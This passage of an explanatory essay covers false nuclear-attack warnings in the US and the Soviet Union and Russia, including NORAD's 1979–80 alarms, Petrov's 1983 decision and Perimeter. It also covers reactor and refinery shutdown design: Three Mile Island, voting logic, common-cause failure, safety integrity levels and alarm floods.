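- A permanent telephone link joined the command posts, so that officers could quickly overrule a false display.
- SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's report with the data coming directly from the sensors first.

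The last change raised SAC's threshold for starting engines. It also used up a little of the time that the early start was meant to save, and that time matters most in an attack from submarines.

### A fault beyond both sensors

Checking satellite data against radar data guards against an error in either one. But both sets of data passed through NORAD's computers, and a fault in those computers or in the systems they fed could produce a false report even when both sensors were working correctly. In November 1979, the agreement between the four command posts was also weak evidence of an attack, because all four were displaying the same false data.

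Officers resolved both alarms by checking the sensors. The satellites and the main radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD. Data from BMEWS and the other radars went only to NORAD. When SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, its officers could check the satellite data themselves, but they had no way to check the BMEWS data independently of NORAD.

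Marsh's estimate of the risk of accidental war depends on that condition. The thesis compares two policies. Under launch on warning, a warning from one kind of sensor would be enough for the United States to fire missiles before any attacking weapon landed. Under the policy then in force, which Marsh calls launch under attack, the United States might also fire before weapons landed, but only after both kinds of sensor had confirmed the threat.

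NORAD had held six threat assessments over false alarms in about six years, so Marsh assumed one false alarm a year. If one kind of sensor were enough, the expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as a year, although the alarm would also have to last long enough to convince the President. If both were necessary, two false alarms would have to overlap for the three minutes needed to launch. For land-based missiles, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first:

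**27 minutes ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ 0.00005**

At one alarm a year, such a coincidence would happen about once in 19,500 years. Marsh regarded this as a minimum, since the two alarms would also have to come from different kinds of sensor and agree on where the missiles were going. The calculation assumes that false alarms arise separately in each sensor, so it leaves out the risk that one fault in the computers that received the sensors' data could imitate both alarms. Two of the four alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose in those computers.

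### The call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff, told the best-known story about these alarms in a 1996 memoir. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blamed exercise tapes for the false warning. The story has been given two dates, one of which is 9 November 1979, the date the National Security Archive gave in 2012.

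That alarm began in the morning, however, while the one on 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. The counts in Gates's story also resemble the 200 and 2,020 missiles on SAC's display that night. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019), revised in 2020 after the release of new records, moves the call to 3 June 1980. In one of those records, Odom mentions listening to that night's conference and calls it "eerie". June 1980 is almost certainly the right date. Gates seems to have attributed the second alarm to the cause of the first, and Kimball repeats the mistake. The records do not confirm the three calls or the one-minute margin, which come from what Brzezinski told Gates.

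### How close the alarms came

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had recognised the error and only people could order a response. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions fit the record. No SAC bomber took off, but crews started their engines before anyone had established whether the warning was real. According to Forden, Minuteman launch crews also received a preliminary warning, as they had in 1979.

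The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, objects that the officers were also lucky in their timing. A Soviet missile test during the alarm, or a serious crisis with Moscow, might have led them to launch bombers or worse. The senators asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack if false data had come first. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski to back forces and command posts that could survive an attack, so that a President could choose when to respond and would not be limited to the five or ten minutes that NORAD could provide.

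False indications did not become rarer after the repairs. NORAD recorded 78 missile display conferences on possible threats in 1979 and 255 in 1983. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new criteria for calling a conference. There were no threat assessments from 1981 to 1983. By then NORAD's staff telephoned the sensor site first, and if the site had detected nothing, they usually looked for a fault in their own equipment.

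## False warnings of missile attack in the Soviet Union and Russia, 1978–1995

The Soviet Union published nothing comparable to the US Congress's reports on its investigations of NORAD's false alarms, so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, gathered the known cases. They include two mix-ups with training or calibration data, a mistaken alert order, a satellite false alarm caused by sunlight, and a research rocket that looked like a missile.

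Soviet engineers planned to check one kind of sensor against another, as the Americans did. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes a 1972 design that combined satellites to detect a missile's exhaust with radars to track the approaching warheads. The design also included over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to detect distant launches, but these proved disappointing and never played a significant role. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that the ordinary radars could give Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes' warning and the satellites perhaps 30. An officer with a satellite alarm would therefore have no radar track to check it against for about half of the missile's flight.

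### Missiles against a black sky

The satellites were called Oko, Russian for "eye". Each followed a long elliptical orbit that took it about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. From there, the American missile fields appeared close to the edge of the earth's disc. Forden and colleagues explain that this view was meant to prevent false alarms, because a missile climbing out of Montana would soon appear against black space, with no sunlit cloud behind it.

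A filter also reduced false alarms. It probably admitted only a narrow band of infrared light, at a wavelength of about 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, where the hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in a missile's exhaust emit strongly. The same gases in cold air absorb light at these wavelengths, so they weakened sunlight reflected from low clouds near the edge of the disc, which had to cross a long stretch of air. The air also blocked the light from a missile's exhaust until the missile had climbed 10 to 15 kilometres in the shorter band or 30 to 40 in the longer one. To reduce false alarms, the designers therefore gave up detecting missiles during roughly the first minute of flight.

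The satellites sent their data to Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow, where a computer checked the data for signs of a launch. Operators could also look at the picture from the sensor. The armed forces accepted the system for service in December 1982.

### 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit. Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana, lay on a straight line between the satellite and the sun. The satellite, the missile fields and the sun could line up like this only near the equinox. Forden and colleagues think there were scattered high clouds over the base. Such clouds lie above most of the air that normally absorbs reflected sunlight, and at that shallow angle they could act as mirrors. This is a reconstruction, but it fits the official investigation's reported finding that the software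 had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting.

The computer reported one launch and, over the next few minutes, four more. With several launches, its warning became one of a "missile attack". The alarm went automatically to the headquarters of the early-warning army and apparently on to the General Staff. At Serpukhov-15 the crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, nevertheless told his superiors that the alarm was false. His later accounts give four main reasons:

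- The operators watching the satellite's picture could not see a launch.
- Petrov expected a real American attack to involve a massive number of missiles, and the computer had reported five.
- An attack out of the blue seemed unlikely, even in a tense year.
- The system was new, and it had given false alarms before.

Petrov reasoned in the way Bayes' rule describes. A surprise attack was unlikely to begin with, and a real one would rarely have produced a report of only five missiles. The computer used the satellite's data but no information about American strategy. The operators saw no launch, but this was weaker evidence of a false alarm than an empty radar screen would have been, because their picture came from the same satellite as the alarm. The picture could reveal a software error but not necessarily a sensor error.

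It is uncertain how Petrov weighed these reasons. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, notes that in some interviews Petrov said the rules forbade him to use the operators' observations, while in others he said their failure to see a launch helped him decide. It also quotes a retired general, Vasily Lata, who said that the satellites were still in trial operation and not yet connected to the control of nuclear forces. His statement conflicts with the acceptance date of December 1982 and with the evidence that the alarm reached the General Staff.

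In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the eastern Atlantic as a backup. It relied on the same physics as the other satellites but viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, so the sun could not dazzle it and the others at once. Engineers also changed the system's hardware and software to filter out reflected sunlight.

### The case that Petrov prevented a war

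NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* gives the standard account, that Petrov may have saved the world from nuclear war. The best evidence for this view is the Soviet leadership's fear of attack. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior intelligence officers, commanders and politicians feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike under cover of NATO's exercises in autumn 1983. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader at the time, had told the KGB in 1981 that its main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear attack. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, believed that if officers had reported an attack, the leaders would have had only a couple of minutes to decide and would have retaliated.

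Petrov's account suggests that the General Staff was telephoning him for more information and that he felt under pressure to act. If he had confirmed the alarm, his superiors would have had a computer warning backed by an experienced officer, at a time when radar was not yet expected to detect any missiles.

Podvig once held a view close to this. *The operational status of the Russian space-based early warning system* (Podvig, 1994) called early-warning satellites vital to both countries' ability to launch on warning, and his 2000 article with Forden and Postol described the events of 1983 as "all but disastrous". The 2025 paper argues that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, because other officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false and a launch order required more than an alarm.

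### Would other officers have caught it?

At least three command centres stood between Petrov and a decision to act: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. In a 2022 article on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig wrote that one of them was certain to have recognised the alarm as false. The 2025 paper says only that this was likely, a claim the evidence supports better.

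On 13 January 1978, a senior Communist Party official was visiting an early-warning radar in the Soviet Far East, and the commander demonstrated the system by running its combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army's headquarters cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. In March 1979, the system processed an American missile track stored as calibration data as if the missile were real. Neither alarm led anyone to start the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

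The mistake of January 1978 closely resembles NORAD's in November 1979, when simulated data reached live displays. It also shows that a higher headquarters could cancel an alarm that the sensor's commander had caused. But that commander knew what he had done and could explain it as soon as someone asked, whereas nobody at Serpukhov-15 in 1983 knew what had caused the alarm.

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles, an automatic order to go on combat alert. One of the roughly thirty centres, a divisional headquarters, obeyed and put its unit on alert. The others recognised the order as a mistake. Podvig argues that such scepticism was widespread because officers knew their equipment was unreliable. This scepticism protected against false alarms, but it would also have raised the risk of missing a real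 attack, as it did among the DEW Line technicians who ignored the Flutter radar's alarms.

### Waiting for explosions

Podvig's second argument concerns what the General Staff would have done if everyone had believed the alarm. He reconstructs the Soviet procedure as follows:

1. The early-warning system raises an alarm and classifies it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.
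2. The duty officer at the General Staff validates the alarm and sets up a conference call with the political and military leaders.
3. If the leaders agree, they send a preliminary command. Until then the missile forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command makes a launch possible but does not order one.
4. The General Staff waits for positive confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
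5. The leaders can then order a launch or decide not to respond, for example if they think that a single missile was an accident.

A false alarm could therefore have led, at worst, to a preliminary command. This account comes mainly from Gennady Khromov, who worked for decades in the Soviet Military Industrial Commission. In notes on his copy of a book Podvig edited, Khromov wrote that leaders could order a launch during an attack only after the first nuclear explosions on their territory. Podvig published the notes in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), along with Khromov's explanation of three Russian terms that Western writers often confuse.

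| Option | Russian term | When the launch order comes |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | *vstrechnyy udar* | Before any warhead lands, on the early-warning system's report |
| Launch from under attack | *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | After the first explosions, while the attack continues |
| Retaliation after riding out the attack | *otvetnyy udar* | After the attack, using the forces that survive |

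(Marsh's "launch under attack", by contrast, did not wait for explosions.)

The Soviet Union chose retaliation after an attack as its main strategy around 1970 because its geography left too little time for a reliable launch on warning, and American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union also began preparing to launch missiles while under attack. The designers of a new heavy missile, the R-36M2, hardened everything from its electronics to its body so it could fly through the effects of nearby nuclear explosions.

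An alarm needs stronger evidence when acting on a false one would do more harm than waiting, which helps to explain why waiting made sense. Launching on warning helps a country only if it saves missiles that the country needs. One Soviet document indicates that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If that was enough to deter an attack, launching early gained little. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, so a launch on warning required very strong evidence.

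Other specialists doubt that the Soviet Union was committed to waiting. Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) points out that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever announced such a policy. The Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) lists launch on warning among the types of strike that the two superpowers developed in the Cold War and have not discarded. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system could technically have launched on warning. His account explains what the procedure required but cannot establish what frightened leaders would have done after sending a preliminary command.

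### Perimeter

Under a policy of waiting, the first explosions might kill the people waiting to give the order. Perimeter, a communication system often called the Dead Hand, was one answer to this problem. Its command missiles would fly over the country and transmit the launch order directly to missiles in their silos, which would then fire without any action by their crews.

The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to give the order itself if nuclear explosions had occurred and contact with the leadership and the General Staff was lost. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes how the system, once someone had turned it on, would use seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to check for explosions. If it found signs of one, it would test the links to the General Staff. If the links still worked and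 perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, it would shut down. If the links had failed, it would pass the authority to launch to the crew of a bunker.

These conditions work like voting logic in which every channel must agree. Neither a broken telephone line nor an accidental explosion that left the leadership in contact would be enough to cause a launch. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer and specialist in nuclear command, told the journalist Thompson (2009) that the system existed to avoid "a tragic mistake". Leaders who received an ambiguous radar signal could turn the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died.

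In the 1980s some officials proposed letting Perimeter work without human input during a crisis, after notifying the adversary. Soviet documents indicate that the leadership did not support the idea. Perimeter returned to the news in September 2026, when The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) described the modernisation of a command bunker in the Ural Mountains. Victor Khalin, a retired general who had worked on the upgrade, wrote that the system could operate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes.

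In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) replied that the system had never been switched off and had offered both modes in the 1980s. He thinks it matters little whether an operator turns a key on seeing a red light or the signal that triggers the light turns the key directly. He is more concerned about automating the earlier steps, where officers in posts like Petrov's assess a warning and leaders decide whether to send the preliminary command.

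### A rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues compared its flight with that of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The rocket dropped its first two stages too low for the Russian radar at Olenegorsk to detect. Its burnt-out third stage then coasted into the radar's view behind the fourth, much as a Trident's discarded first stage follows its second. The fourth stage climbed at a speed and height similar to those of a Trident's second stage, and the nose cone came off about when a Trident's would.

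The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A Trident missile on the rocket's course could have been carrying warheads meant to explode high in the atmosphere and blind the radars before a larger attack. Forden and colleagues concluded that the radar computers had almost certainly been programmed to raise an alarm when they detected such a course.

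This time Russia could check the radar warning against satellite data. The satellites covered the land-based missile fields in the United States and would have detected a large launch, so the lack of a detection was good evidence against an attack from land. It was very little evidence against an attack from submarines, because the satellites could not monitor the Atlantic and Pacific for Trident launches. That gap in coverage may explain reports that Russian leaders followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

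The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his Cheget, the portable terminal known as the nuclear briefcase, to speak to his commanders during the incident. Forden, Podvig and Postol accepted in 2000 that Yeltsin had taken part in assessing the alarm, but Podvig now thinks Yeltsin probably did not use the terminal. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and a 2014 message from Blair to Podvig suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. The only direct testimony for the activation is Yeltsin's. The argument against it rests largely on the lack of confirmation, which is weak evidence on a subject this secret, so the question remains open.

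Whether the terminals were active matters less to the danger than the story implies. Even if they were, the leaders' next step would have been to send a preliminary command, and no account suggests that they did. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. Norway later updated its notification procedures.

### The person, the second sensor and the policy

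In 1983, by his own account, Petrov telephoned his superiors within two minutes. The radars could have contradicted the satellite only about 15 minutes into the supposed attack, when no warheads appeared. After about half an hour, the absence of explosions would have confirmed that the warning was false.

Petrov's importance therefore depends on whether the leaders would really have waited. If they followed the procedure that Khromov described, others would have had plenty of time to correct a mistake by Petrov. If they were prepared to launch on warning, they would have had to decide at about the time the radars could first help them, and Petrov's opinion might have been the best evidence they had. The testimony about procedure favours Podvig's view, according to which Petrov was the earliest protection but the policy was the strongest.

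Russia may since have weakened that policy. In its 2020 nuclear doctrine, it reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024 it added data on "the massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which includes aircraft and cruise missiles. Neither condition requires an explosion or explicitly requires the attack to be nuclear. Podvig reads the wording as allowing launch on warning, though it may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and he doubts that the underlying procedure has changed. If it has, false alarms have become more dangerous. The 2024 wording also adds new kinds of ambiguous signal, since large numbers of aircraft take off for exercises as well as attacks.

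The quality of the sensors would then matter much more. Postol (2022), in *A Route to Armageddon*, argued that Russia's poor satellites and the growing power of American nuclear forces had pushed it into a "doomsday posture". Podvig thinks that Russia depends on satellites less than the United States does. In December 2025 he suggested that only one of Russia's newer Tundra satellites might still be working, because the others had stopped correcting their orbits (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2025). He softened that conclusion a month later (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2026). Oko satellites had to hold precise orbits to see missiles against the background of space. Tundra satellites can apparently look straight down, so they may not need such precise orbits, but they have to pick out missiles against the sunlit clouds that Oko's designers had tried to avoid.

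## Reactor and plant shutdown systems after Three Mile Island

Engineers let nuclear reactors shut down automatically because operators can restart them after a needless stop, whereas nobody can recall a launched missile. On 28 March 1979, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut down as designed within eight seconds of the first fault. About half of its core melted anyway, because the staff misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water.

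### The first minutes at Three Mile Island

Pumps at this kind of plant push water through the core under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. The hot water then passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, into steam that drives the turbine. A tank of water and steam, called the pressurizer, keeps the pressure steady. A trip stops the nuclear reaction, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of full power, so the core is safe only if it stays under water.

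The Three Mile Island accident began with a spurious trip. Water had probably leaked into the compressed-air lines that operated the valves of a purification unit. The valves closed, and the feedwater pumps tripped at 36 seconds past 4 a.m.

- At 2 seconds the safety system shut down the turbine. Pressure in the reactor's own water rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened.
- At 8 seconds the reactor tripped, and control rods dropped into the core.
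- At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open.
- At 2 minutes falling pressure started two emergency pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.
- About two and a half minutes later an operator, Edward Frederick, stopped one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.
- At 5½ minutes the water in the reactor began to boil.

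The control panel had a light for the relief valve, but it showed only whether electric power was holding the valve open. That power had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a backup valve.

Frederick cut the injection because the water level in the pressurizer was high and rising. The plant had no instrument to show whether water covered the core. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the staff assumed the core was covered as long as the pressurizer level was high enough. That inference usually works, but this leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so escaping water flowed up into the pressurizer on its way out. Steam forming in the core then pushed more water into it. The operators had been trained never to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control.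 They began draining water from the reactor while it was already losing water through the leak.

Both gauges were working, but the level gauge suggested too much water while the pressure gauge suggested a leak. The automatic injection responded correctly to a real danger, and the operators overrode it as if it had been a false alarm.

The temperature of the pipe downstream of the relief valve was another clue. An emergency procedure stated that 200°F there meant an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered ordinary readings of about 200°F. Zewe recalled seeing about 230°F during the accident and put it down to leftover heat. The recorded temperature reached 285°F. Because the old leak had brought the normal reading so close to the limit, a reading above the limit was no longer strong evidence of an open valve.

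More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," the operator Craig Faust told investigators. For eight minutes nobody noticed that closed valves were keeping emergency feedwater from the steam generators, and a maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights. The delay did little damage by itself, but it distracted the crew from the open relief valve.

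President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause. The control room had no way to suppress unimportant alarms. It displayed pressure and temperature, but nothing showed directly that the two together meant boiling. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, had warned that operators at another plant had made the same mistake with their emergency cooling, but no new instructions followed.

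Afterwards the NRC required plants to show the relief valve's actual position and how close the water was to boiling. At reactors of this type, the relief valve had opened at 2,255 pounds per square inch and the reactor had tripped at 2,355. The NRC had operators lower the trip to 2,300 and raise the valve's setting to 2,450, so that the reactor would trip first and the valve would rarely open. As a result, the reactors tripped more often.

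### From sensor to valve

*Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) describes the usual parts of a shutdown system. Sensors measure quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow. Electronics compare the readings with set limits, and the logic sends commands to the equipment that carries out the shutdown, which engineers call the final element. In many reactors, the final elements are circuit breakers that cut the power holding up the control rods, which then fall under their own weight. A power failure also drops the rods, so the design is fail-closed. In a refinery, the final element is often a spring-loaded valve that closes when its air supply is released.

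Designers keep this chain separate from the ordinary control system, which constantly makes small adjustments to hold the plant at its working values. If the two systems shared a sensor, one fault could both cause a danger and disable the protection against it. For example, if a level gauge sticks at "half full", the control system will keep filling the tank, and a shutdown system that reads the same gauge will do nothing. Separate sensors, wiring and power supplies make this less likely.

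The weakest part limits the whole chain. Three excellent sensors cannot close a stuck valve.

### Counting votes

A channel is one sensor with the electronics that turn its reading into a vote to trip. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of voting to trip spuriously in a given period and a 1% chance of failing to vote when a trip is needed. Suppose also that channels fail independently and that a false vote lasts until the end of the period.

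If either of two channels can trip the plant (one out of two), the chance of a spurious trip is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. The system misses a real danger only if both channels fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If both channels must agree (two out of two), the chance of a spurious trip falls to 0.01% and the chance of missing a real danger rises to about 2%.

Two-out-of-three voting reduces both errors. Two or more of the three channels have to be wrong together, and the chance of that is

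**3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%**

The same calculation applies to spurious and missed trips, so adding a third channel cuts the rate of each to about a thirtieth of a single channel's. Moving a threshold could not reduce both. Many reactors have four channels and trip when any two signal a trip, so technicians can take one out of service for testing and still have two-out-of-three voting.

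### When the channels fail together

On 25 February 1983, the protection system at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey sent a valid signal to shut down the reactor. Opening either of two circuit breakers in series would have dropped the control rods, but neither opened. An operator shut down the reactor by hand less than half a minute later. Investigators found that both breakers had also failed three days earlier, when an operator pressed the manual button at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. Poor maintenance had caused the same type of small device to stick in both breakers.

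Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They often model it by assuming that a fixed share of each channel's failures, known as the beta factor, affects every channel at once. The table compares fully independent channels with channels that have a beta factor of 10%. Each channel still has a 1% chance of each error.

| Voting rule | Spurious, independent | Missed, independent | Spurious, 10% shared | Missed, 10% shared |
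|---|---|---|---|---|
| One out of two | 2% | 0.01% | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| Two out of two | 0.01% | 2% | 0.11% | 1.9% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Two out of four | 0.06% | 0.0004% | 0.15% | 0.10% |

Shared causes make two-out-of-three voting about four times worse on both counts, and one-out-of-two voting misses eleven times as many dangers. The four-channel system worsens most, because its chance of a miss rises about 250-fold, to roughly the 0.1% that shared causes add to every arrangement. A fifth identical channel could not lower that figure.

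Designers respond with equipment that works differently. After Salem, the NRC had plants connect the automatic trip signal to a second device in each breaker. This device opens the breaker when it receives current, while the one that stuck was supposed to open it when current stopped. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry*, a 2020 report by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, mentions a more general 1984 rule on reactors whose rods fail to drop, which required backup equipment of a different kind from the main protection system.

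The right beta factor is hard to establish, particularly for digital equipment, where identical channels can run the same faulty program. Liu and colleagues cite a study of reports from 2005 to 2015 in which 18 of 97 digital failures were confirmed or potential common-cause events. That proportion is not a beta factor, because some of the 18 were only potential cases and the reports leave out many minor faults. Their own review of a larger industry database found 636 possible digital failures between 1997 and 2023, but the records gave no cause for 88.5% of those involving hardware and 61.2% of those involving software, so nobody can calculate from them how often channels failed from a shared cause.

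### Safety integrity levels

A trip must be more reliable where the danger is greater. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and its companion IEC 61511 applies them to process plants such as refineries. For a trip that must act less than once a year, each level covers a range of average probabilities that it will fail when needed.

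| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

A plant might find that a vessel would burst once in ten years without a trip, and decide to tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The trip can then fail at most once in 500 demands, or 0.2%, which is in the SIL 2 band. Two-out-of-three sensors and a pair of shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow, would fail about 0.04% of the time if their faults were independent. With the 10% of shared failures assumed above, the total is about 0.23%, which exceeds the 0.2% limit.

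The figure also depends on how often technicians test the valve, because a valve that stands open for years can seize without anyone noticing. If a valve seizes once in 50 years on average and technicians test it every year, it stays stuck for an average of six months before they find the fault, so it has about a 1% chance of being stuck when needed. Testing it every five years raises that chance to about 5%.

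A safety integrity level (SIL) limits only how often a device fails to shut the plant down when it should, so a device that shut the plant down needlessly every week could still qualify for SIL 3. IEC 61511 requires the designer to state a maximum rate of these spurious trips, but each plant sets its own limit.

### The hazard of a needless trip

A reactor trip changes temperatures and pressures within seconds and relies on pumps and valves that may have stood idle for months. Most trips end safely, but at Three Mile Island a routine trip was complicated by a stuck valve and a misleading indicator light. A trip also removes a large power station from the grid, which can trigger other trips.

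The median American reactor had 7.3 unplanned automatic trips in 1980 and zero by 2000. The Nuclear Energy Institute counted 285 unplanned trips at American reactors in 1988, 80 in 1998 and 48 in 2019. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) gives official counts of 46, 42 and 41 events for 2020, 2021 and 2022, though one trip can appear in more than one of its categories. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally of notices to the NRC, gives an average of 41 trips a year over the last five full years and 19 in 2026 up to 10 November, a pace that would lead to about 22 for the year. The number of reactors has fallen by only about a seventh since 1988, so closures explain little of the decline.

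These figures include trips that the plant needed. Johnson and Ma group spurious trips with turbine trips and other events that did not directly impair heat removal, in a broad class called "general transients". That class made up 34 of the 41 events in 2022, and the totals do not show how many were spurious. Operators also start many trips by hand, including 315 of the 779 that NukeWorker has logged since 2011.

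The Nuclear Energy Institute attributes part of the decline to the removal of components whose failure alone could trip a plant. Its members had a financial reason to remove them, since a reactor takes about 11 days on average to return to nearly full power after a trip, according to NukeWorker. The institute also ran the NRC's risk models for six types of reactor, using equipment data from before and after these improvements. Events that can start an accident had become three times rarer on average, and the estimated frequency of core damage had fallen by a factor of 4.3.

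Since 1988, however, the NRC has excluded trips with no loss of safety equipment from its list of possible accident precursors, because most of them carry relatively little risk. This is consistent with the institute's result, because hundreds of trips a year give the rare bad combination many chances to occur, even if each trip is unlikely to produce it.

### Milford Haven and the alarm flood

A lightning storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales, on the morning of 24 July 1994. Staff kept one large unit running while they tried to stabilise it. One vessel's outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open, and the operators kept pumping in flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into the pipes to the flare, which burned off unwanted gas. After about five hours a corroded pipe broke and released some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. The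 blast injured 26 people, none of them seriously, and repairs cost about £48 million.

Before the explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, the operators trusted a false valve indication, as those at Three Mile Island had. They also had far too many alarms. Two operators received 275 in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, and the designers had given 87% of the refinery's alarms high priority. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also criticises displays that gave no overview of the process, a modification that nobody had properly assessed, and the attempt to keep running a unit that should have been shut down.

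Engineers call a burst of alarms an alarm flood. It differs from a run of false alarms because most of its alarms may be true. When a pump stops, the flow, pressure and temperature downstream may all cross their limits and set off alarms, but the later alarms add almost nothing to the first. They can also hide an alarm with a different cause. At Milford Haven, a flood of alarms hid warnings that the flare system was filling with liquid.

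The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published its guide EEMUA 191 in 1999. EEMUA 191 recommends no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. It describes more than 100 in that time as excessive and likely to make operators give up on the alarm system. The final alarm rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 in ten minutes.

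The American standard ISA-18.2, from 2009, defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response. A signal that requires no response may go on a display or into a log, but it should not sound. Staff review each alarm and write down its likely cause, what the operator should do, how much time there is to do it and what will happen if the operator doesn't respond. They then assign each alarm a priority, usually giving only about 5% the highest. Software can also silence alarms that follow predictably from another alarm or from equipment that staff have deliberately shut down. But if the software misidentifies the state of the plant, it can silence an alarm that mattered.

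After Milford Haven, the Health and Safety Executive recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. Following this recommendation means relying more on automatic trips.

### Must such systems fail?

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had written a paper for the Kemeny Commission, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last too quickly for operators to work out what is wrong. At Three Mile Island, a leak into an air line, closed feedwater valves, a stuck relief valve and a misleading light combined within 13 seconds.

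Perrow argued that adding safety devices does not necessarily help, because they add parts and connections that can fail in new combinations. Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of management, since complexity requires people on the spot who can use their judgment, while tight coupling requires staff who carry out a rehearsed procedure at once. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

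The Kemeny Commission also called an accident like this one "eventually inevitable", but for a different reason. It blamed poor training, confusing procedures, badly designed controls and the failure to pass on warnings, all of which people can correct.

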